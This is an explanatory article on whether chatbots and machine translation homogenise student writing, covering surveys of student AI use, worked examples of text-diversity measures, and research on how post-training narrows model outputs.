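# Homogenisation of student writing and thinking by chatbots and machine translation

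## What homogenisation means and how students use chatbots and translation tools

Homogenisation is a rise in the similarity of texts or ideas across a group of people, whether or not the quality of each one changes. In education, the word has come to refer to the worry that students' work may be growing more alike because many of them now write, revise and translate with the same few chatbots and machine translation tools. For example, suppose thirty students in a class each write an essay on whether cities should ban cars from their centres. Each essay is clearly written and well organised, and would earn a decent mark. But after reading ten of them, the teacher can predict that the next will discuss air quality, then small shops, then a "balanced approach" that phases the ban in over five years.

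She is bothered by how similar the essays are as a group. Homogenisation describes similarity across a set of essays, so it makes no sense to ask whether a single essay is homogenised.

The wording, ideas and reasoning in the pile may each have narrowed. Wording has narrowed if the same phrases keep turning up, and ideas have narrowed if everyone writes about air quality and nobody about the bus driver's working day. Reasoning is the route from evidence to conclusion. One student might generalise from a city that has tried a ban, while another might start from a principle about who owns public space. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) divides the subject similarly, into language, perspective and reasoning, and argues that all three are at risk. It also holds that variety of expression reflects deeper differences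 in how people think. If so, a loss of varied wording is a warning that ideas and reasoning may be narrowing too. But two students can make the same point about small shops in quite different words, so evidence about wording can't replace evidence about ideas, or vice versa.

### Neighbouring problems

Homogenisation differs from plagiarism, which concerns one text and a source that its author has hidden. Thirty students who honestly settle on the same three arguments make their class's essays more alike without copying anything. A student who copies a forgotten pamphlet from 1911 commits plagiarism but makes the essays more varied.

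Similar writing isn't necessarily bad writing. The University of Warwick's *Positive & Polished*, a press release of December 2025, summarises a study of 4,820 student reports in which the language grew more formal and more positive in tone after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, while grades did not change. Matthew Mak, the psychologist who led the study, sees a possible threat to the variety of students' voices. He may be right, but homogenisation means that the differences between students' writing shrink, and a change in the average can't establish that. Thirty essays can all become more formal and still differ from each other as much as before.

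Loss of skill concerns what one student can do without the tool. It can happen without homogenisation, since students who lose skill could still write essays that differ from one another. Some recent evidence on loss of skill comes from PISA, the test that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs for 15-year-olds. According to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026), students who never or almost never drafted writing assignments with AI scored 509 in science, against 481 for those who did so every day or almost every day, after an adjustment for family background. EconoTimes' *German Survey Finds 92% of Teenagers Have Used AI Applications* (2026) reports the OECD's caution that students who already struggle may simply be more likely to turn to a chatbot. Whatever the cause, science scores don't measure whether these students'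 essays resemble each other.

Schools also make texts alike on purpose. A chemistry department might require every lab report to follow the order method, results, discussion. The department chose that order, told its students about it, and can change it next term. When students use chatbots, their essays may converge on features that nobody in the school has chosen.

### Trying the definition on awkward cases

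Suppose thirty students write their own essays and then correct only the spelling, so that a dozen spellings of "accommodate" become one. A program that compared the essays letter by letter would find them more similar, and the definition, read literally, would count this as homogenisation. But the students' arguments have not changed, and neither has surface diversity, the variety of words and phrasing. Only the spelling has become uniform, so a claim of homogenisation means little until whoever makes it specifies what has become more alike.

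Students' writing can also homogenise without chatbots. If a teacher drills a class in a single template (claim, two reasons, objection, rebuttal), the students' arguments become more alike in order, and probably in much of their phrasing too ("Some may argue that..."). This standardisation is deliberate, but it is still homogenisation, and the definition should include it. School essays resembled one another long before 2022, so a researcher who finds thirty similar essays written with a chatbot has to compare them with what the same class, taught the same template, would have written without it, not with thirty entirely original essays.

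Homogenisation is harder to judge when thirty students in a class ask the same chatbot for an angle and each takes a different suggestion. Their essays may be as varied as they would have been without the chatbot, or more so if half the class would otherwise have written about air quality. But if three hundred such classes draw on the same thirty suggestions, nine thousand students share thirty angles, when on their own they might have found hundreds. Whether the essays have become more alike therefore depends on the size of the group being compared. It also depends on the suggestions' conceptual diversity, the variety of ideas, themes and viewpoints behind the words, since several of the thirty may express the same theme in different words.

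### How the tools produce text

Chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that developers have trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could follow the text so far. After "Cities should ban cars because they", "pollute" might get a high probability and "hum" almost none. The software picks one token, usually by a random draw that favours likely tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. An essay takes a thousand or so rounds of this. A model with only this training just continues text, so developers then tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, a stage called post-training. Sourati and colleagues stress that next-token prediction remains the main driver of the output even after post-training. Students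 who type similar requests into the same chatbot therefore draw on nearly the same probabilities, which is one reason to expect similar answers.

A dedicated machine translation tool, such as Google Translate or DeepL, is closely related to a chatbot but has a narrower purpose. Developers usually train a neural network (a program that adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until its output fits the examples) on sentences paired with their translations. One part of the network turns the source sentence into lists of numbers that represent each word in its context. Another part builds the translation piece by piece, choosing each piece based on those numbers and the words already in place. The tool chooses the wording, but the content comes from the source text. It normally looks for a highly probable translation rather than drawing one at random, so entering the same sentence twice tends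 to produce the same result. Chatbots now translate too. *Found in translation, lost in education*, a study of university translation teaching in Macao, notes that language models, though not designed for translation, have begun to compete with the established tools and even to surpass them. But a student can ask a chatbot to translate and improve a text in one request, and the chatbot may then change the content as well.

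### What students use them for

How much a tool could narrow a student's work depends on which parts of the work the student uses it for. A student who asks for an explanation, some angles or an outline may still write every word herself, so the tool may shape her topic and argument but not her phrasing. A student who asks for a draft leaves nearly everything to the tool. Polishing mainly affects the wording, although a request to "make this better" can also change the argument. When a student writes in one language and uses a tool to translate the text into another, the ideas remain the student's but most of the final phrasing comes from the tool.

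The most detailed current figures come from *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), a poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates carried out in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank. It found that 95% had used AI in at least one way that academic year, and 94% had at some point used generative AI to help with assessed work. Help with understanding and ideas was by far the most common use: 61% had asked for an explanation of a concept, 49% for a summary of an article and 40% for research ideas, while 39% had used AI to structure their thoughts. Fewer had used it for drafting. A quarter had generated text and edited it before putting it into their work, and 12% had put it in directly, up from 8% a year earlier and 3% the year before that. HEPI asked about polishing and translation only in a broader question that covered use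 for any purpose, including hobbies and jobs. In response, 37% said they had edited their writing with tools such as Grammarly, and 31% had used translation or language support such as Google Translate, down from 35%.

So the most common uses of chatbots in assessed work can leave no chatbot wording in the essay. If they make essays more alike, the similarities will be in the ideas and structure, and a teacher looking for telltale phrases will miss them.

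The University of Warwick press release makes a stronger claim, citing a "recent sector-wide survey" in which up to 88% of students reported using ChatGPT for assessments. It doesn't name the survey, but the source is very likely HEPI's previous poll, of 1,041 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2024, which matches the claim in both figure and subject. *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) reports the results. The poll's question was much looser than the press release implies. The questionnaire defined generative AI with ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot as examples, then asked which of a list of uses students had "ever done" in preparing assessed work. The 88% are all those who ticked at least one use, so they would include a student who once asked Copilot to explain p-values for a lab report. Having a concept explained was the most common use, at 58%.

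The narrowing to ChatGPT may come from HEPI's own announcement, where Freeman writes of "generative AI tools such as ChatGPT". The 2025 report is also inconsistent about another figure. Its summary gives 18% as the share of students who included AI-generated text directly in their work, but the body gives 18% as the share who edited the generated text first, and the 2026 edition puts direct inclusion in 2025 at 8%. For concerns about essays sounding alike, the relevant figure from the 2025 poll is the quarter of students who drew on AI-generated text in drafting, not the 88%.

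Many students in the German surveys use dedicated translation tools. Von Garrel and Mayer (*Künstliche Intelligenz im Studium*) surveyed students across Germany in 2023 and 2025, reaching 4,910 students at 395 universities in the second round. Colin (2025), in *ChatGPT in higher education*, reports that 91.6% of them used AI tools, up from 63.2%, and that ChatGPT and DeepL were the most popular. Kaim (2026), in *Studierende und KI*, gives DeepL's share in that survey as 44.8% and cites a newer survey by Hoffmann and colleagues in which about half the participants combined ChatGPT with translation tools. The British figure of 31% comes from a differently worded question, so the gap between the countries is only suggestive. A survey of 4,048 people by the writing centre at Goethe University in Frankfurt found that 89% of students used tools such as ChatGPT or DeepL in academic writing, mainly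 to get started on a topic, brainstorm, or revise language and style.

Students of foreign languages use translation tools more. Merhye and Nasr surveyed 949 foreign-language undergraduates and found that 93% used DeepL and 83% used Google Translate. *Use of machine translation in foreign language education* (Klimova, 2025) found that Google Translate was the most popular tool among 99 Czech and international high school and university students, ahead of DeepL and ChatGPT. Neither sample is representative of students in general.

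AI use is common among school pupils, but daily use is less so. EconoTimes reports that 46% of students in OECD countries used chatbots for learning at least weekly in the 2025 PISA round, while the OECD's *Student school life and beyond* puts almost daily use for schoolwork at about one in five. In the German JIM survey of 1,200 people aged 12 to 19, conducted in the early summer of 2026, about 92% had used AI. Three quarters of those, or about 69% of the whole sample, had used it for homework or learning. Digital Watch's *AI use among students surges as chatbots reshape schoolwork* cites a Pew Research Center finding that 54% of 13- to 17-year-olds in the United States have used chatbots for schoolwork. *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) gives a higher figure of four in five teens, but it combines use for schoolwork with use for emotional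 support.

All these figures are self-reported, and there is some reason to doubt them. *Style, Sentiment, and Quality of Undergraduate Writing in the AI Era*, the paper behind the Warwick press release, covers reports by 2,000 psychology undergraduates, none of whom disclosed using AI, despite clear guidelines. Students risk less by admitting AI use in a survey than in marked work, so the surveys are probably more accurate. But Stephenson and Armstrong found that fear of being accused of cheating is still the most common thing that puts students off AI, and students with that fear have little reason to admit pasting in a chatbot's text. The 12% who admit it are therefore probably a minimum.

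## How similarity across a set of texts is measured

Researchers can measure the similarity of a set of texts in several ways, and one measure can rise while another falls. Four invented essays on school uniforms show how. Each essay is nine words long and makes three points, to keep the counting simple. The students write once on their own and once with a chatbot.

| Student | Alone | With a chatbot |
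|---|---|---|
| Amira | Uniforms are cheap. Uniforms are fair. Uniforms are itchy. | Uniforms save money. Bullying becomes rarer. Students concentrate better. |
| Ben | Uniforms are cheap. Uniforms are hot. Uniforms are sexist. | Uniforms lower bills. Teasing declines sharply. Attention improves noticeably. |
| Chloe | Uniforms are fair. Uniforms are ugly. Uniforms are wasteful. | Uniforms reduce spending. Mockery loses ammunition. Everyone feels included. |
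| Dev | Uniforms are safe. Uniforms are smart. Uniforms are colonial. | Uniforms protect budgets. Nobody gets ridiculed. School spirit grows. |

The assisted essays read better and repeat very few words. But all four students now argue that uniforms save money and reduce bullying, and none of them still mentions the itching. Their arguments differ only in whether they add concentration or a sense of belonging.

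### Variety of words

The simplest measure of surface diversity is the type-token ratio. Linguists call every running word a token and every different word a type, so for a text with N words, V of them different:

TTR = V / N

The four unassisted essays contain 36 words in total, of which 12 are distinct ("uniforms", "are" and ten adjectives), so the ratio of distinct words to total words is 0.33. The assisted essays also contain 36 words, but 33 are distinct, which gives a ratio of 0.92. By this measure, the chatbot has made the set much more varied.

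The comparison is fair only because both sets are equally long. As a text grows, words like "the" and "of" keep recurring and new words appear less and less often, so the ratio falls. A 300-word essay will nearly always have a higher ratio than a 3,000-word essay by the same student. Linguists have devised several corrections for the effect of length.

The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) uses a window of fixed width, say 50 words, and slides it along the text one word at a time. It is the average of the ratios in all k windows:

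MATTR = (TTR₁ + TTR₂ + … + TTRₖ) / k

*Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?* (2026), a study of presidential speeches, recommends this version because the plain ratio changes with text length.

A second correction, HD-D, imagines drawing 42 words at random from the text. For each different word, it takes the probability that the word turns up at least once in the draw, and then adds up these probabilities. If a word occurs f times, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then:

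HD-D = sum over all types of [1 − C(N − f, 42) / C(N, 42)]

The total is the number of different words that one would expect to find in a random 42-word sample.

The Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity (MTLD) works through the text in order. As *Reviews Matter* (2018), a study of fan fiction, explains, the program updates the type-token ratio after every word. When the ratio drops to 0.72, the program counts one "factor" and starts again from the next word, and any words left over at the end count as part of a factor. It then repeats the process from the end of the text backwards, and averages the two results:

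MTLD = ½ (N / F forwards + N / F backwards)

A 400-word essay with five factors forwards and four backwards scores (80 + 100) / 2 = 90, so its author writes about 90 words before the repetition reaches the threshold. The measures' developers chose both settings, the 42 words and the 0.72, empirically. MTLD would be useless for the uniform essays. It is also unreliable for very short texts, and *PSI-Bench* (2026), which tests simulated patients, applies it only to conversations with at least 100 words from the patient.

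All these measures were designed for single texts, so high scores don't show that essays differ from one another. Thirty students could each score highly while using the same rich vocabulary. Joining their essays into one long text doesn't always help, because a 50-word window nearly always falls within one essay and so rarely includes both uses of a phrase that two students share. HD-D works better because a random draw from the joined text mixes words from different essays.

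### Overlap between essays

Other measures compare essays in pairs. Rouge-L, which researchers first used to check automatic summaries, looks for the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words and the two texts have m and n words, the score combines the shared fraction of each:

P = L / m, R = L / n, Rouge-L = 2PR / (P + R)

Amira's and Ben's unassisted essays share seven words in order ("uniforms are cheap uniforms are … uniforms are"), so their score is 7/9, or 0.78. Their assisted essays share only "uniforms", which gives 1/9, or 0.11.

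To get from pairs to a whole set, Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, defined the homogenisation score of an essay d as its average similarity to the other n − 1 essays on the same topic:

hom(d) = [sum of sim(d, d′) over all other essays d′] / (n − 1)

The set's score is the average over all its essays. For the uniform essays, it falls from 0.69 to 0.11, so word overlap, like the type-token ratio, indicates that the chatbot has made them less alike.

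Padmakumar and He hired 38 writers and collected 100 essays from them under each of three conditions, then compared lists of the essays' main points using Rouge-L. Similarity was 0.1536 among essays written without help and 0.1660 among those written with InstructGPT, an early model tuned on human feedback. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it's hard to say what it would mean to someone reading the essays.

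Compressing the texts is a quicker alternative. A program joins all the essays into one file and compresses it with gzip, which saves space by storing repeated strings only once. The original size divided by the compressed size measures how repetitive the essays are. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found that this ratio captures much the same information as slower counts of repeated phrases. Because the ratio measures wording, it does not reflect that "save money" and "lower bills" make the same point.

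### Comparing meanings with embeddings

To get past the wording, most recent studies use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands of them, that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be thought of as an arrow, and the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows a and b:

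cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of the arrow. Two arrows pointing the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. Suppose three essays had embeddings of just two numbers: (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). All three arrows have length 1, so the cosines are simply 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96, and their average, 0.79, is the set's average pairwise similarity. Some researchers report distance instead, as *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) does:

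D = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × sum over all pairs of (1 − cos(zᵢ, zⱼ))

For the three essays D is 0.21, and a higher D means a more varied set.

An embedding should place "Uniforms save money" close to "Uniforms lower bills", but embeddings also respond to style, so this measure may still miss the lost ideas. The unassisted essays all have the same "Uniforms are…" frame, which could make them look more alike than their ideas are. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) treats embeddings as a mixture of meaning and style, so it fixes a set of measures in advance instead of relying on one.

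The choice of embedding matters too. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) repeated its tests with two other embeddings of meaning and one designed to capture style. Most findings held for the other embeddings of meaning, but the style embedding couldn't detect diversity of meaning. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, BERTScore, an older related method that uses embeddings to match texts word by word, failed to distinguish journalists' news texts from models' summaries. Most of the other scores showed a difference.

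*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues more broadly that nobody has checked embedding similarity against human judgements at the scale at which researchers now make claims about homogeneity, and that a few of the numbers in each embedding can dominate the cosine. It proposes asking people how similar the texts are and seeing which measure agrees with them, which is simple but laborious. Until someone does this for student essays, a small change in their average cosine is weak evidence that their ideas have become more or less alike.

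### Counting ideas

Another method is to count the ideas directly. The unassisted uniform essays make twelve points, ten of them distinct (two students say "cheap" and two say "fair"), so the distinct share is 10/12, or 0.83. The assisted essays also make twelve points, but only four are distinct (money, bullying, concentration and belonging), so the share is 4/12, or 0.33. The assisted essays have nearly three times the vocabulary variety of the unassisted ones but fewer than half as many distinct ideas.

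Counting ideas requires deciding when two ideas are the same. If "itchy" and "hot" are both treated as complaints about comfort, the unassisted essays contain nine ideas, not ten. Padmakumar and He automated this decision by having a chatbot model summarise each essay in about seven key points, then having a program merge points that were similar enough. With a strict rule for merging, 98% of the points in the unaided essays were distinct, against 95% for those written with InstructGPT. With the loosest rule, the figures were 54% and 49%. The percentages mean little on their own because they depend on the rule, but the InstructGPT essays were less diverse under every rule. The program judged similarity by word overlap. One model had phrased all the points, which reduces the risk that the same idea was counted twice because it was worded differently.

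*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) combines the two approaches. A model extracts three to five key points from each essay, and the researchers then compare embeddings of the points. This removes most of the students' individual style, but it may also remove some of their ideas. If a student writes about one blazer passing through four cousins, and the model records "uniforms save money", an unusual point has become a common one. Both groups' essays go through the same process, but the group with more unusual points can lose more of them, so the method could understate a real difference.

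### The diversity growth rate

A count of distinct ideas depends on how many essays there are. The diversity growth rate therefore measures how much each additional essay brings to the pool. In its simplest form, with U(n) standing for the number of distinct ideas in n essays, growth from m essays to n is:

G = [U(n) − U(m)] / (n − m)

Amira's unassisted essay starts the pool with three ideas. Ben adds two, Chloe two and Dev three, making ten. Each essay after the first therefore adds an average of (10 − 3) / 3 = 2.33 ideas. In the assisted set, Amira again starts with three ideas, Chloe adds one (belonging), and Ben and Dev add none. The rate is (4 − 3) / 3 = 0.33, a seventh of the unassisted rate.

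In 2025, Moon, Green and Kushlev introduced this measure in *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*. They analysed 2,200 college admissions essays in three preregistered studies, with hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance. Applicants wrote the human essays between 2018 and 2022, according to Apeejay News' *AI essays less diverse than student writing*, so almost none could have involved ChatGPT. GPT-4 wrote essays in response to the same prompts.

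Each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay, and the gap widened as the pool grew. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports that human essays added roughly two to eight times as much diversity of meaning to the pool as GPT-4 essays across the three studies. Yet, as Apeejay News reports, individual GPT-4 essays often seemed creative and sometimes scored as high as or higher than the human ones for creativity, so someone reading one or two of them would have had little reason to suspect a lack of diversity across the set.

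Moon and colleagues then tried to close the gap by prompting GPT-4 to be creative, changing its generation settings, and having it reason step by step before writing. These changes made individual essays more original, but the pool of GPT-4 essays still grew more slowly than the human pool.

However, the comparison is between applicants and a model writing alone, not between applicants with and without a chatbot. Admissions essays are largely about the applicant's own life, so two thousand applicants have different lives to draw on, while a model given only the admissions prompt has to invent one. An applicant who asks a chatbot to polish a story about her grandmother's bakery has already supplied the material. The figure of two to eight times is therefore probably close to a worst case, in which every applicant gives a chatbot only the prompt and submits whatever it returns.

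GPT-4 is also an old model, released in March 2023, and developers have since replaced it several times. Later evidence on whether the problem has gone away is mixed. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, describes a study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett in which chatbots matched or exceeded people's creativity on individual tasks but gave answers very similar to one another's. Using a different chatbot may therefore not help much. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), which collected hypotheses and stories from a large group of online participants, found that collective diversity was better preserved when people and models interacted in smaller steps and the models behaved less uniformly.

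The strongest dissent comes from a university class project that was not peer reviewed. *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing*, by Ghods, Liu and colleagues, found that models' stories were as varied as people's once the models were given a little context, such as the opening of a human author's story. The researchers warn that the project may reveal more about flaws in the measures than about homogenisation. But the result fits the bakery example, since a model given different starting points is less likely to produce the same story.

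### Comparing the spread of scores

For features such as how well an essay's paragraphs connect, there may be no list of ideas to count. A researcher can instead give every essay a score and ask whether the scores have bunched together. The homogenisation index does this using the variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean:

HI = 1 − (variance of assisted essays / variance of unassisted essays)

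Suppose a teacher marks the four uniform essays for organisation on a scale of 1 to 5. Writing alone, the students score 1, 2, 4 and 5, with a variance of 2.5. With the chatbot they score 4, 4, 5 and 5, with a variance of 0.25. The index is 1 − 0.25/2.5 = 0.9, meaning 90% of the original variance has gone. An index of zero would mean no change in variance, and a negative index would mean the scores had spread out.

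In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) applied the index to 6,875 essays. Unlike the earlier measures, the index does not show whether two essays have similar content. Two essays that both score 4 for organisation might make completely different arguments.

It also depends on the scale having room at the top. Dev already had 5 on his own, so his score couldn't reflect any improvement in his essay. If the teacher had marked out of 10, the assisted essays might have received 5, 6, 8 and 9, and most of the apparent convergence would have disappeared. A marker who is reluctant to award the top mark creates the same problem lower down the scale. In Inoshita and colleagues' study, scores for the connections between paragraphs clustered near 4 out of 5 after the chatbot revised the essays, however weak or strong the originals had been. The essays may have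 become that similar, or the marker may have been unable to tell one competent essay from another. Asking several teachers to rank the revised essays would help settle which. If they largely agreed on the order, the essays would still differ in ways that the scale had missed.

In that study, the language model GPT-5 marked the essays, and GPT-5-mini, a smaller model by the same developer, produced the revised versions. GPT-5 scored every essay three times with very similar results, which shows that its marking was consistent but not that it was right. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports that language models can't be relied on to indicate student performance accurately. Inoshita and colleagues themselves cite evidence that language models used as markers favour model-generated text.

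The index would be distorted if the marker were more generous to weak essays than to strong ones, or if fluent chatbot prose hid differences that a teacher would notice. Equal generosity to every essay wouldn't distort it, since adding half a point to each score leaves the variance unchanged. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* found rank correlations between human and GPT scores of 0.77 for creative essays and 0.73 for argumentative ones, where 1 would mean that both put the essays in the same order. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because a rank correlation doesn't measure whether the two markers agree about how far apart the essays are.

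### Length, topic and unknown users

Chatbots change the length of essays, which can interfere with nearly every measure in this section. When Inoshita and colleagues had the model simply improve an essay, the average length fell from 3,173 characters to 2,865. When they asked for a stronger argument with counterarguments, it rose to 5,111. A plain type-token ratio would tend to score the shorter essays higher, even if the vocabulary were equally rich in both sets. Length also affects embeddings, as the title of *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) suggests. Longer texts tend to get more similar embeddings, so a chatbot that padded every essay could appear to narrow the students' ideas.

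One crude way to control for length is to cut every text to the length of the shortest, as *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* does with news summaries. With student essays, this removes the endings of the longer ones, where some students first say what they think. A study should at least report text lengths alongside the similarity scores.

Topic can affect the similarity between texts more than anything else does. Two essays about car bans will resemble each other more than either resembles an essay about the electoral college, so researchers have to compare essays on the same topic, as Padmakumar and He did. Even when the question stays the same, the topics people choose can change over time without any chatbot involved. Applicants who described a personal challenge in 2021 probably wrote about the pandemic far more often than those who answered the same prompt in 2018.

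Another difficulty with comparing essays from before and after ChatGPT's release is that nobody knows which of the later applicants used a chatbot. *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, makes such a comparison with 372,793 college applicants. Suppose 30% of the later applicants used a chatbot, any two chatbot essays have a similarity of 0.7, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.5. Only 9% of pairs consist of two chatbot essays (0.3 × 0.3), so the average rises from 0.5 to 0.518. A strong effect on chatbot users could easily look negligible in the whole group.

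Researchers can try to estimate from a text whether its writer used a tool, and *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026) relies on such estimates for admissions essays. Using them to study homogenisation risks circular reasoning. If a detector picks out essays because they read like typical chatbot prose, those essays will resemble one another whether or not a chatbot wrote them.

Researchers can instead control who uses the tool. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) took essays that people had written in 2021 and compared human revisions with revisions by language models working from the same kind of expert feedback. In an embedding of the essays' meaning, the human revisions shifted the essays slightly and in various directions, while the models' revisions shifted them further and mostly in the same direction. Both sets of revisions started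 from the same essays, so a change of topic or a different group of writers can't explain the contrast. But the models revised each essay without its author, whereas a student using such a tool can reject a suggestion or restore her own sentence.

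## Why chatbots give different students similar text

When thirty students ask a chatbot whether cities should ban cars, it answers each request separately. It normally has no access to the other students' conversations, so it can't steer away from arguments it has already given them, as a student could after seeing a neighbour write about air quality. The similarity of its answers therefore depends on how the model spreads its probabilities over the possible answers and on how much the students' requests differ.

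### Likely continuations

A model's probabilities reflect how often words follow one another in its training text. People have compared time to a river for thousands of years, so a model asked for a metaphor about time gives "river" a high probability. For *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, researchers at Stanford collected 750 such metaphors from 15 recent models, and 80.5% included a river. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* describes the same pattern in stories, where models tend to repeat or recombine elements that are very common in their training data.

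But prediction alone needn't make answers less varied than people's writing. If a tenth of the training text on car bans discussed bus drivers, a model that reproduced this frequency exactly would mention them in about three of the thirty answers. The answers would vary about as much as thirty texts picked at random from the training data.

### An early test with a tuned and an untuned model

Padmakumar and He tested whether learning to predict text is enough to make a model's users write more similar essays. In each session, a writer produced three essays of around 300 words on different topics. They wrote one alone, one with InstructGPT and one with GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, in random order. When working with a model, the writer could press the tab key to see five possible continuations, and could accept, edit or ignore them.

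The writers relied on the two models about equally. They accepted suggestions about 70% of the time, and the model's text made up 36% of the average essay with GPT-3 and 32% with InstructGPT. Yet only InstructGPT made the essays measurably more alike. With GPT-3, the similarity score rose about a third as much, and the rise was not statistically significant. The passages writers typed themselves stayed as varied as before, so the extra similarity came from the text InstructGPT supplied.

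This suggests that post-training matters more than prediction, though the experiment doesn't quite isolate the effect of post-training. The GPT-3 essays fell between the other two groups on repeated phrases and distinct points, so GPT-3 may have had an effect too small to detect in 100 essays. OpenAI had also built this version of InstructGPT on a newer base model than the GPT-3 in the experiment, so post-training wasn't the only difference between them.

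### What post-training removes

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3 through its training, using the copies that its developers publish after each stage. Each copy answered every prompt 16 times, across 15 sets of tasks, and the researchers measured diversity as the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The ordinary chat version had 34% of the base model's diversity, and a version that reasons before answering had 38%.

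Most of the reasoning version's loss of diversity came in the first stage of post-training, when the model learned to imitate example answers that all came from two other models. This stage removed 62% of the base model's diversity. To make the chat version, the developers trained this copy further on examples from more sources, which restored about 40% of the lost diversity on a typical task. They then tuned it on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other, which removed another 23% of the base model's diversity.

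Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, which base models often give. On one set of programming problems, only 38% of the decline remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers. Creative writing has no such wrong answers to remove. An automated judge rated the reasoning version's stories above the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. Their phrasing also became more varied, with a score that rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but the average distance between their meanings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. As with the assisted essays on school uniforms, better and more varied prose made the narrower range of content harder to notice.

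The mathematics of preference tuning helps explain the narrowing. Developers usually want the model to produce answers with a high reward, a score based on people's preferences, without straying too far from the base model. A number β sets how strongly the training discourages straying, and the ideal solution is:

tuned probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the base model is equally likely to open an essay in style A or style B, and 60% of raters prefer A. The standard way of turning preferences into rewards gives A an advantage of log(0.6 / 0.4). The weight on the penalty for straying from the base model, β, is commonly set to 0.1. At that setting, the tuned model becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely to open in style A as in style B, so about 98% of its essays open in style A. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori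 and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) traces the loss of diversity to this penalty, which in its usual form makes models give too much weight to majority opinions. The paper proposes a version that lets developers control diversity separately.

Raters may also have a taste for the familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and compared the ratings for overall helpfulness. Raters tended to give higher marks to the answer that an untuned model considered more probable. If the reward includes a bonus for typical text, equal to α times the logarithm of the base probability, then the solution becomes:

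tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good answers, only the first factor makes a difference. Suppose 50% of the base model's answers use an argument about air quality, 30% use one about small shops and 20% use one about bus drivers. If α is twice β, γ is 3. Cubing the three probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 78%, 17% and 5%. The argument about bus drivers becomes a quarter as common, although no rater thought it was worse.

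Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias a fundamental cause of the narrowing. It is probably one of several, since Olmo's reasoning version had lost most of its diversity before preference tuning began. The fixed template that chat software wraps around each request may contribute too. *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, found that this template significantly limits the range of answers.

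### Why switching chatbots changes little

If each company's post-training narrowed its model's answers in a different way, a class that used several chatbots would still get varied answers. Wenger and Kenett (2026), in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, tested this by giving models and people the same three creativity tests. Respondents listed unusual uses for an object such as a fork, wrote a chain of words in which each suggests the next, and named ten words as unrelated as possible. According to their preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), they tested 22 models and 102 people, but used only one model from each of seven companies in the main comparison. The table gives the average distance between two respondents' answers, and a higher number means more variety. The effect size is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread within the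 groups, and anything above 0.8 counts as large.

| Test | Seven models | 102 people | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Word chains | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

The gap persisted when Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word answers to the uses test (0.708 against 0.850), so a shared sentence style can't explain it. On a longer version of that test, five Meta models scored 0.441 for variety and models from different companies scored 0.445, so a student would have gained almost no variety by switching companies.

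*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, studied more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, using requests that people had actually sent to a chatbot. The researchers collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to a request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

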